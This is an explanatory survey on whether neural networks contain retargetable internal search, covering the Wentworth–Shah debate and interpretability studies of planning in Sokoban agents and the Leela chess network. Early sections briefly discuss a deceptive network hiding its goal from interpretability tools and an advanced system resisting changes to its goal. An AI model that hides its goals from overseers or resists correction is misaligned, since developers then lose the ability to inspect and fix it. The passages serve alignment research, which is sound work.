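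Wentworth answered that developers should replace only the goal of the outermost call, the problem that all the others serve. On the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, the leg to Sacramento is an inner call. To send the car to Denver, developers would have to replace "Seattle" and let the routine choose new intermediate stops. If they forced "Denver" into every call, the routine could no longer solve a smaller problem on the way to the larger one. The place that stores the goal therefore holds different goals at different times, and developers have to recognise which one belongs to the outermost call. If training has fixed the outermost call's goal, that goal is the mesa-objective.

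Shah didn't see a very strong reason why retargeting would fail on such a design, but he expected more problems once someone worked out the details. For example, he did not see where the network's concepts would be in this design, and the proposal depends on connecting one of them to the search.

They disagreed about people as well. Shah asked whether someone who fully understood a human brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget that person's search. He expected not, because he thought search plays only a minor role in people too. Wentworth thought it would basically work. As evidence that people can direct their planning at almost any goal, he listed tasks from a colleague's job, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he thought most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits, and that someone whose planning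 had a single permanent target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human. Both views therefore leave a large role for habits, which an edit to the search would not directly change.

### Partial tools and hidden goals

Shah's other main reason for preferring the complicated schemes was that even weak interpretability tools improve them. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools only show which neurons are active, one debater can point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Such tools don't help with retargeting, because developers can't edit a search they haven't located. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended mainly on this point and on whether retargetable search exists. Shah acknowledged that, under some background assumptions, the benefit of weak tools might not reduce existential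 risk at all.

One commenter objected that a deceptive network would try to hide its goal, so developers would need tools it could never trick. Someone replied by suggesting that developers run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, an expensive precaution proposed by the researcher Lee Sharkey. They could then examine a goal as soon as it formed, before the network could disguise it. Another commenter thought early retargeting could make later deception unlikely, because an advanced system would resist changes to its goal and so would protect a good one.

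This solution may not work early in training, because the network may not yet have the concept that developers want to use. If they wait until it understands human intentions well, it may also understand its own training well enough to mislead them. If they act early, they have to connect the search to a cruder concept. One commenter listed getting safely through this early period as an open problem, and suggested that keeping the system in a well-isolated test environment might solve it.

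### Pointing at the right concept

A critic writing in 2024 compared the problem of crude concepts to talking with an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. The altruist probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer, but "soul" is the only word available. A yes or no might lead to the right decision that day but to strange conclusions later, as the altruist reasons further from the answer.

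Networks learn concepts only as precisely as training requires. A network's concept of what the user intends could work for every request in its training data and be vague everywhere else. A search that targets this concept might behave well at first, but as the network learned finer distinctions, the old concept could correspond to any of several new ones, only one of which is what the developers meant. The search can also cause problems, because a good planner may consider unusual plans that lead to situations where the concept has no clear meaning.

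A perfect definition of the target would not help by itself. Retargeting connects the search to what the network already represents, so the result can't be more precise than the network's own concept. The critic suggested making retargeting part of every training step, for example by rewarding the network for having the right search target. Training would then favor learning that concept in detail. But developers would have to specify the target well enough to train on it, which brings back the outer alignment problem, and a poor stand-in would be risky.

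### Is a prompt already a new goal?

People change what language models work towards all the time, by typing a different request. Around the end of 2024, Thane Ruthenis argued that this might make retargeting easy in practice for systems like OpenAI's o-series, language models trained to reason at length before answering. He expected such systems to get much of their ability from generating many candidate solutions and discarding the bad ones. The candidates might be judged by the model itself, following a target given in the prompt, or by an outside program that checks proofs. In either case, changing this one small component could change the goal of the whole search. Ruthenis also found it ironic that machine-learning researchers were now excited about the inefficient kind of search that Shah had expected training to avoid.

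Shah stood by his original view. He had expected for years that early powerful systems would be expensive to run, but he thought that getting better results by thinking longer was very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was unsure whether superintelligent ones would. He agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget through the prompt or the evaluator, and noted that this was already true of any chatbot.

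But he was assuming that there is an alignment problem to solve. If changing the prompt still works on a superintelligence, he said, then dangerous misalignment did not arise, which he considered plausible. Retargeting is meant for the case where it did. A model that follows instructions only because doing so serves some other objective would also start a new task when the prompt changed. In Wentworth's terms, the prompt would have changed an inner call but not the outermost one, and the model's answers might look the same either way.

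## How can planning be told apart from good heuristics?

Before researchers can find search inside a network, they have to decide what would count as finding it. This proved difficult, so the first experimenters adopted narrow definitions that they could test. Their tools for reading and editing activations can each make a network seem to plan when it doesn't, or hide a plan that is there.

### Saying what to look for

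In *Searching for Search* (November 2022), NicholasKees and janus, then at Conjecture, pointed out that the 2019 definition of an optimizer uses the word "search" without explaining it. Some programs, such as A\*, clearly search, but people disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent do. The clear cases generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine what remains. If search meant anything that narrows many possibilities down to a few, it would include an image classifier, which reduces an enormous range of possible pictures to a single label. Classification does not seem to be the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers.

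People often search without listing candidates, as in Wentworth's example of the shopping trip. A chess player may look for threats first, because any good plan has to deal with them. Chess masters also think in compressed units, such as a familiar group of pawns, and their advantage in remembering positions disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. A network that worked in these ways might never represent a complete sequence of moves, so an experiment designed to find one would miss the search. Compressed representations are also harder to distinguish from noise.

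Another researcher, who drafted a follow-up in 2022 and published it in 2024, concluded that the project may be too confused to be worth pursuing. The follow-up lists ten kinds of step that a search might combine, including generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, ranking them without scores and merging several into one. A definition broad enough to cover every combination would be too vague to check a network against, because it would require little more than starting with some options, repeatedly turning them into new sets of options and ending with an action. A narrow definition is easier to check, but the network may use another kind of search, or an approximation that no person would have designed.

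The follow-up also argues that there may be no sharp line between search and heuristics. Even a thermostat could be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". And because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, a network can only approximate an open-ended search, using a heuristic for each step. The follow-up's most damaging objection is that many procedures that count as search have no consistent objective, so finding the search may not lead to the network's goal, as safety researchers hope it will. For example, a network could rank route A above route B, B above C, and C above A, leaving no single goal to read or replace. The follow-up suggests looking for individual steps instead, such as evaluation, and piecing together the larger process from those. Most experiments have taken this approach.

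### Definitions that experiments can use

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate having a plan from searching for one. They call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions. Let $z_t$ be the network's activations now, $s_k$ a possible later situation, $a_k$ the action the network will take there, and $m$ a simple model such as a linear probe. The first condition is prediction:

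$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average, for } k > t.$$

The second is causality. If someone changes $z_t$ so that $m$ predicts different actions, the network must then take those actions. In Maze A, for example, the probe should already give "up" for the last square of the bottom row while the agent is still at S. If an edit makes the probe give "up" for S itself, the agent should set off along the top route.

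Neither condition restricts where the plan comes from, so a program could meet both by recognising Maze A, fetching a stored route and following it, without considering any alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore count a program as searching only if it also compares several plans, as described earlier.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, chose a requirement between the two. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning usually required an explicit world model, but this one allows any method of prediction. Bush and colleagues look for evidence of evaluation, such as the agent avoiding or improving a bad plan. An agent that drafts one route, detects that it is blocked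 and repairs it could therefore meet their definition of planning without meeting Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search. Both groups studied the same type of Sokoban network, so their conclusions differ partly in wording.

### What probes can and cannot show

A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned for that answer. It predicts the answer with the highest score. One of Bush and colleagues' probes predicts, for each square of the Sokoban board, whether a box will later leave that square and in which direction. It has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never) and uses 32 activations per square, so it has only 160 weights and little room to memorise its training data.

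Raw accuracy is a poor measure here because "never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would score highly. Both Sokoban groups therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds.

A probe may also score well by computing the future moves itself. In Maze A, anyone who knows the rule of thumb can predict all four of the program's moves from the map, although the program works out only one move at a time. A probe could do the same from any copy of the map in the activations. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on data that represents the situation but contains no learned plan. Bush and colleagues used the raw board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used a copy of the chess network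 with random weights. Their probe correctly predicted a future move's destination 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on the random one.

A baseline probe that reads one square of the raw board is easy to beat because it has no information about the other squares, whereas the network's activations at that square may include information from the whole board. When Bush and colleagues let their baseline read a block of nine squares, it improved significantly but still performed much worse than the probes on the network. Beating such a baseline shows that the network has processed the board in a useful way, but that processing need not be planning.

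Even information the network computed may go unused. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested language models as they completed rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. Only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information there. The others continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Activations at the line break can contain information about the rhyme simply because the model attends to that earlier word. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can find, from a "causally active planning site", which only an intervention can establish.

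A probe can also be mislabeled. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that predict "king safety" from the activations of a chess network. These probes might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety.

A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stores its plan as a list, with one entry for each of its next ten actions. These probes could read the activations for the whole board, but they did only a little better than their baseline. The per-square probes did far better with 64 times fewer weights. Someone who had tried only the list format might have concluded that the agent had no plan. In 2022, *Searching for Search* had warned that researchers with a general hypothesis in mind end up testing one specific format.

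### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change that information and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they overwrite some of the network's activations with values from a run on a different input. Mazes A and C make a good pair because they differ only in the bottom right square, three steps from S. Comparing routes gives "right" as the first move in Maze A and "up" in Maze C, while the rule of thumb gives "right" in both.

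A researcher would run the network on Maze C (the "corrupted" input) and save its activations, then run it on Maze A (the "clean" input) with the activations of one part replaced by the saved values. If the first move changes from "right" to "up", that part carried information about the distant square that the network needed. But the network could still have been using a learned rule such as "go up if the bottom right corner is a wall".

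The choice of inputs determines what activation patching can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that record the language. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a chess position that had a large effect on their network's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network's, because simple heuristics should mostly ignore such changes. This makes patching more likely to find look-ahead, but it does not rule out a sophisticated heuristic that only the stronger network has learned.

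Patching can also go in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B, and a researcher patches only A.

| How the output depends on A and B | Corrupted A in a clean run | Clean A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | output breaks | no change |
| Needs only one of them | no change | output recovers |

Patching corrupted values into a clean run shows whether a component is necessary, and patching clean values into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Both Jenner et al. and Ma and Rui patched corrupted values into clean runs, which can miss a component if another one does the same job. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the metric can also change the results.

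### Measuring an effect in log odds

Chess researchers usually report the effect of an intervention as a change in the log odds of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability $p$, its log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Jenner and colleagues report that one of their patches lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average. Starting from a probability of 50%, where the log odds are 0, this leaves odds of $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$, or a probability of $0.153 / 1.153 \approx 13\%$. A fall of 1.5 would leave 18%. The same fall in log odds changes the probability by very different amounts depending on the starting probability.

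| Probability before | After a fall of 1.88 in log odds | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 5 |
| 90% | 58% | 32 |
| 50% | 13% | 37 |
| 10% | 2% | 8 |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a scale such as log odds because a transformer builds its output by adding contributions together. A component that adds 2 to an option's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed. The change in log odds is similar in both cases. However, a change in log odds does not necessarily mean that the network's choice changed, since a move that falls from 99% to 94% is still the favourite.

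### Removing a component

Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching instead in most situations. A component may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them. Ablation can also put the network into a state unlike any from training, in which case worse play reflects general damage.

Comparison ablations help to rule out general damage to the network as the explanation for an ablation's effect. Jenner and colleagues zeroed a single number that sets how much information one component moves between two particular squares, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the component's other 4,095 such numbers together. If zeroing the single number has the larger effect, general damage is a poor explanation.

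Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Some networks have backup components that become active when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation would have shown only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

### Steering with a probe's vector

The weights of a linear probe also tell researchers how to edit the activations. Adding $w_k$ to $g$ raises the probe's score for answer $k$, which is how Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent plan a longer route than it needed. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more controlled edit:

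$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $p$ is the probe's vector and $\alpha$ is the desired score. This is the smallest change that brings the score up to $\alpha$, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. The agent may carry on as before if $\alpha$ is too low, or start to act at random if it is too high.

Random vectors of about the same length as the trained probes' vectors provide a baseline, which can be surprisingly high. In levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, random vectors made it take the long one about 30% of the time, while the probes' vectors did so at least 90% of the time.

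A weak effect is hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for the agent's own walking direction that had an F1 score of 72%, but edits based on it produced the intended move in only 7% of cases. Bush and colleagues had far more success with almost the same information in a similar agent. They used simple handmade levels, edited several squares at once and repeated the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels, edited only the current square and suspected that the unedited squares still held contradictory information.

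An edit with a strong effect might still trigger the next action directly, without changing any plan. To address this, Bush and colleagues checked that the agent completed the whole long route, and decoded its plan again after the edit to see whether it had changed.

### Extra time and larger puzzles

Two other tests examine only behaviour, by giving the agent extra time or layouts it has never encountered. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), a DeepMind study, used both on a Sokoban network and found that extra time helped. It concluded, cautiously, that such an agent can show "many of the behavioural characteristics of planning".

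A system can benefit from extra time without comparing plans. Dead-end filling, for example, works in rounds, so stopping it early leaves some dead ends open. Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the puzzles that need more thinking time are those on which A\* has to examine more positions, which would be a more specific sign of search. They found no such relationship. This suggests that the network does not work like A\*, but it could still use another kind of search. Researchers can learn more from extra time if they also use a probe to check whether the decoded plan improves while the agent stands still.

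Solving large unseen puzzles rules out memorised solutions but not good heuristics, such as the left-hand rule for mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, to accept larger ones, and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much extra computation time it had. These corridors are straightforward and don't require much comparison of routes, so the failure may only reflect a limit on how far the network can carry information.

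A network can give a wrong answer even when its planning mechanism works. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that a network gets wrong, to find out whether its look-ahead failed or other learned tendencies overrode it. Success on a task does not show that a model planned, either. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B completes a rhyming task by improvising, although earlier work had found planning in Claude on the same task.

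### From decoded moves to an objective

The possible findings can be ranked by how much they would show about a network, starting with the weakest.

| Finding | What can support it | What may still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| Future actions are decodable | probes that beat their baselines | the network does not use the information |
| The decoded actions affect behaviour | patching, ablation or steering | the network follows a stored route |
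| The network computes consequences | patching or ablation aimed at the predicted result of a future action | it examines only one line |
| The network compares alternatives | probes that find several plans and their ratings, with edits to a rating changing the choice | many separate preferences produce the ratings |
| An explicit objective does the comparing | an edit to the criterion that redirects choices in many new situations | the match breaks down outside the situations tested |

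The first two findings are enough to establish a causally represented plan. To establish planning as Bush and colleagues define it, researchers must also show that the network computes consequences. For search, they must show that it compares alternatives, and for a mesa-optimizer, that it has an explicit objective as well.

To test whether a network computes the consequences of an action, researchers have to separate the action from its predicted result, which is difficult because editing one often changes the other. Jenner and colleagues tried to separate them by blocking information about what a piece could do after a future move, while leaving the network able to represent the move itself. If the block worsens the network's choice of current move, the network was probably using the consequences.

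Decoding one route early and a different one later doesn't show that a network compares plans, since it may have revised a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues observed such changes but found neither simultaneous plans nor a value attached to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not search. Low confidence is justified because the values might exist in a form that their probes could not read.

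An explicit objective would be the hardest thing to find, because nobody knows what form it takes in a trained network. In A\*, the objective is a location, and in a chess engine's tree search it is a rule for evaluating positions. The retargeting that Wentworth proposed would also be the most demanding test. To pass, the network would have to work out good plans for a new goal, in puzzles it has never encountered, after an edit to the goal alone. Steering a box along a longer route does not meet this standard, because the researcher chose the route and the box still ends up on a target.

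## Does a chess network look ahead, and does it compare lines of play?

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines code that explores a tree of possible continuations with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The network can also play alone, using a single forward pass to turn a position into a probability for every legal move. That pass contains no programmed search, yet a slightly smaller version of the network earned Lichess ratings above 2600 this way, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone to find out whether it looks ahead before it moves.

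Leela's developers trained this network on games that an earlier network had played using tree search. Training adjusted the weights so that the network's move probabilities matched the moves the search had favoured. In Conjecture's terms, the network is therefore an amortised optimiser, which leaves open whether it looks ahead internally.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. At the end, it scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network similarly stores information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

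In this research, a "move" is one player's turn, which chess players call a half-move. The first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next turn.

### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Strong players judge many positions at a glance, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had extracted from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers used only puzzles whose best line has at least three moves.

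They then filtered the puzzles using a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. If the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line, they discarded the puzzle as too easy. They also discarded it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves, because when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, and researchers would not know which one to look for. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody can predict the third move if the second is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

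After this selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, up from 47%. This usually means the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent has captured it. The results are therefore mostly about hard tactical sacrifices, and are weak evidence of how Leela plays ordinary positions.

Activation patching also needs an altered version of each position. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also rejected candidates that made the position much better for the player, because the alteration might only have introduced a new, stronger move. Of the rest, they used the one that changed the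 weak network's move probabilities least.

### A knight sacrifice, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A player who considered only the first two moves would see only the loss of a knight.

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered version of this position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect because the network computes the score for the knight move partly from that square. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although the rook would not arrive there for another two moves.

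The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, leaving out the altered square and the target of the first move. These maxima averaged 0.55, which is only enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

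The second move's target square shows no comparable effect in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little information about it. Or deleting the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, in which case patching could not reveal a representation of the reply even if the network had one.

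### How the information gets from one square to another

If the rook's future move to h4 helps to justify the knight's move to g6, information has to travel between those squares. In a transformer, components called attention heads do this. Each head calculates a weight $A_{ij}$ for every pair of squares, and square $i$ receives

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the information that the head reads from square $j$. A head therefore has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ weights of this kind in each forward pass, and Leela's 360 heads have about 1.5 million altogether.

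Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the target of the third move to the target of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most just before layer 12 and the first move's square matters most after it.

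The effect is striking for a change to one number, but the same change did much less in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route. In puzzles where the first and second moves have different targets, the comparison even reversed, and the other 4,095 weights mattered more. The head may be specialised for sacrifices.

Other heads seem to carry information in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. Their weights follow the way a piece moves, so a "knight head" mainly connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting the weights in sample positions. The network's input already includes, for each square, which other squares a piece could reach in one move, so the network did not have to learn all of this geometry.

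Such heads are useful for judging the current position, so their existence is little evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network also uses them for future moves. In the knight puzzle, their method would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble working out what the rook attacks from there.

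They ran this test on puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece or information from a random square had little effect. This experiment is the study's best evidence that Leela computes consequences.

### Reading the third move from the activations

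To find out whether the activations specify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 calculates its weights. Given the target $t_1$ of the first move, it assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the target $t_3$ of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A square scores highly if its activations match those of $t_1$ in a way the probe has learned to recognise. This probe gave the earlier figures of 92% on the trained network and 15% on a random one. Its accuracy peaked after layer 12. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

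The accuracy is high partly because of how the puzzles were selected. They all have one best line, a predictable reply and a solution that Leela finds, whereas a quiet position may have no definite third move to decode. The patching results for the same squares suggest that Leela also uses the information about the third move.

The published version of the study extended the findings to the network's other output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. Jenner and colleagues attributed this to the layers that the two outputs share. They did not claim to have found search. They followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. They had no full description of the algorithm and did not know how look-ahead combines with heuristics in ordinary positions. They also thought that chess might favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

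### Calculation or long patterns?

In 2024, one critic accepted the measurements but explained them differently. A strong player recognises whole combinations, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook check on the h-file, and Leela could have learned thousands of such patterns. To check whether one applies, it would have to look at the squares where pieces will need to go, so those squares would matter causally and a probe could read the third move from them. The critic's distinction is that a procedure for calculating moves generalises to unfamiliar positions, while a network that relies on patterns has to see many examples of each one before it learns exactly when that pattern works.

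If Leela chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has calculated the mate, its estimate of its chances of winning should also be high. If it recognises a promising type of move without calculating the rest, the estimate may stay low. The critic looked for this difference in composed chess problems, which seemed a good test because composers design them to be hard to guess and they look unlike positions from real games. From 193,704 problems on a German website, the critic kept 1,895 that follow normal rules and have exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten full moves.

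Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It did better on the longer mates than on the shorter ones, although a program that searches would find the longer ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% in mates where it chose correctly, however long the mate was, and about 30% where it chose wrongly. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate dropped to zero, even where Leela had picked the winning move.

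The critic concluded that deliberate calculation might occasionally help Leela solve puzzles but could not account for a substantial part of its success. Jenner replied that these puzzles were probably too hard for the network. He thought it often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. His team had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle in which the weak network found the first move. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select positions that neural networks are bad at.

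The critic's results are evidence against the idea that Leela runs a general search that it can apply to any position. They are weaker evidence against look-ahead in the kind of puzzle that Jenner and colleagues selected, since a network might follow a line for three moves without being able to follow a nine-move mate to its end. The test also differs from the original study in two ways at once, with harder puzzles and an unfamiliar style of position.

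Jenner and the critic ended up disagreeing less than their titles suggested. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. He did not think there was a sharp boundary between pattern recognition and search, whereas the critic thought there was one and expected a network that crosses it to replace much of its stored knowledge with a general procedure. The critic suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a general look-ahead procedure should transfer to them quickly. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning might not have settled the disagreement.

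### Five and seven moves ahead

Checking whether the same components work at different depths is a more direct test for a general procedure. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) does this with the same network, using the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the earlier study and another 2,200 whose best line has exactly seven moves. To get enough long puzzles, Cruz relaxed the filter to let the weak network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%.

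Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square, numbering each new square in order. The knight puzzle has the targets g6, g6 and h4, so it belongs to group 112. A puzzle with three different targets belongs to group 123. A five-move puzzle labelled 11223 has a capture on the first square, a capture on a second square and a final move to a third. Cruz analysed only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

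Head L12H12 had a large effect in group 112 and a much smaller one in the other groups. No single head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123. The effect of patching the last target square in a sequence depended mainly on how that square related to the two target squares before it.

| Last three targets | Three-move example | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|---|
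| same, same, new | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| all different | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
| new square, then the same one again | 122 | 11233 | weak |

The order was the same for the third and fifth moves, and roughly the same for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth or seventh target back to the first in some groups. The network seems to reuse this head at different depths, as one would expect if it followed a procedure rather than memorising each combination separately. But the head did not behave as the rule predicted in some groups, such as 12334. L12H12 also responded more strongly when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active when it did not. The network seems to have several specialised, reusable mechanisms, none of which handles every kind of line.

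Cruz concluded that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target had a small effect in most groups, and probes predicted it only slightly better in the trained network than in a random one. Cruz placed the seventh move near the limit of what the network can do. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, with a clear causal effect in several groups.

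Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, even though patching their squares had no significant direct effect. The opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than Leela's fifth. Leela may represent replies less directly than its own moves, and it is unclear whether it uses them. This matters because search in a two-player game normally has to consider what the opponent might do. Both studies also selected puzzles in which the reply was nearly forced.

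### Two lines in one forward pass

Leela's look-ahead counts as search only if it covers several lines and chooses between them by where they lead. Cruz therefore looked for positions where two lines compete. Leela had to give each of two first moves at least 30% probability. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to a particular reply, and then at least 70% to a particular third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and one of the lines had to be the correct solution, without ending in checkmate. Only 609 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all these conditions.

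Patching the target square of the first move in one line (B) made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other line (A). This is unsurprising because that square directly affects B's score. More informatively, patching the target of B's *third* move often had the same effect, and the reverse held for A. L12H12 moved information from the third move to the first separately within each line. Leela therefore appears to process at least two continuations in the same forward pass, and what it represents about each one affects its choice of move.

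Patching can raise one first move's probability by lowering the other's score, even if no component compares the lines directly. Suppose the two first moves, A and B, have the same score, so each has a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, softmax raises A's probability to 73%. The comparison can take place entirely in this last step, where the network turns scores into probabilities.

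Even so, this resembles a narrow search over two candidates, provided that each score reflects the predicted outcome of its line. That has not been established, because nobody has blocked the consequences of the third move in both lines, as Jenner and colleagues did for one, and checked that the choice changes accordingly. A set of multi-move patterns that each add to the score of a first move could produce the same patching results. Cruz acknowledged that he could not definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. His sample was also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in the groups he reported in detail. In at least half of the 609 puzzles, Leela noticeably favored one of the lines.

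A later study of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, suggests that candidate moves are normally processed separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer with a simpler one in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "squares this bishop can reach". The researchers removed features one at a time, measured how much each removal changed the probability of a given move, and kept the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves.

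They measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, and removing a feature affected later features for the same move far more than those for the rival move.

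Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. It fits the idea that Leela scores the candidates side by side and compares them only at the end. But the network's design encourages separate scoring whatever the scores are based on, because it calculates each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. A network that used only heuristics, with no look-ahead, might keep its candidates just as separate.

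One of their examples also shows how unreliable the scoring can be. White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and gives a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence. A search that looked only one move ahead for checkmate would avoid this error.

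### Solutions that later layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and two colleagues found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed what remained to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped early. They then ran a tournament between these shortened versions.

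| Last layer used (numbered from 0) | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| none, input only | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14, the full network | 2268 |

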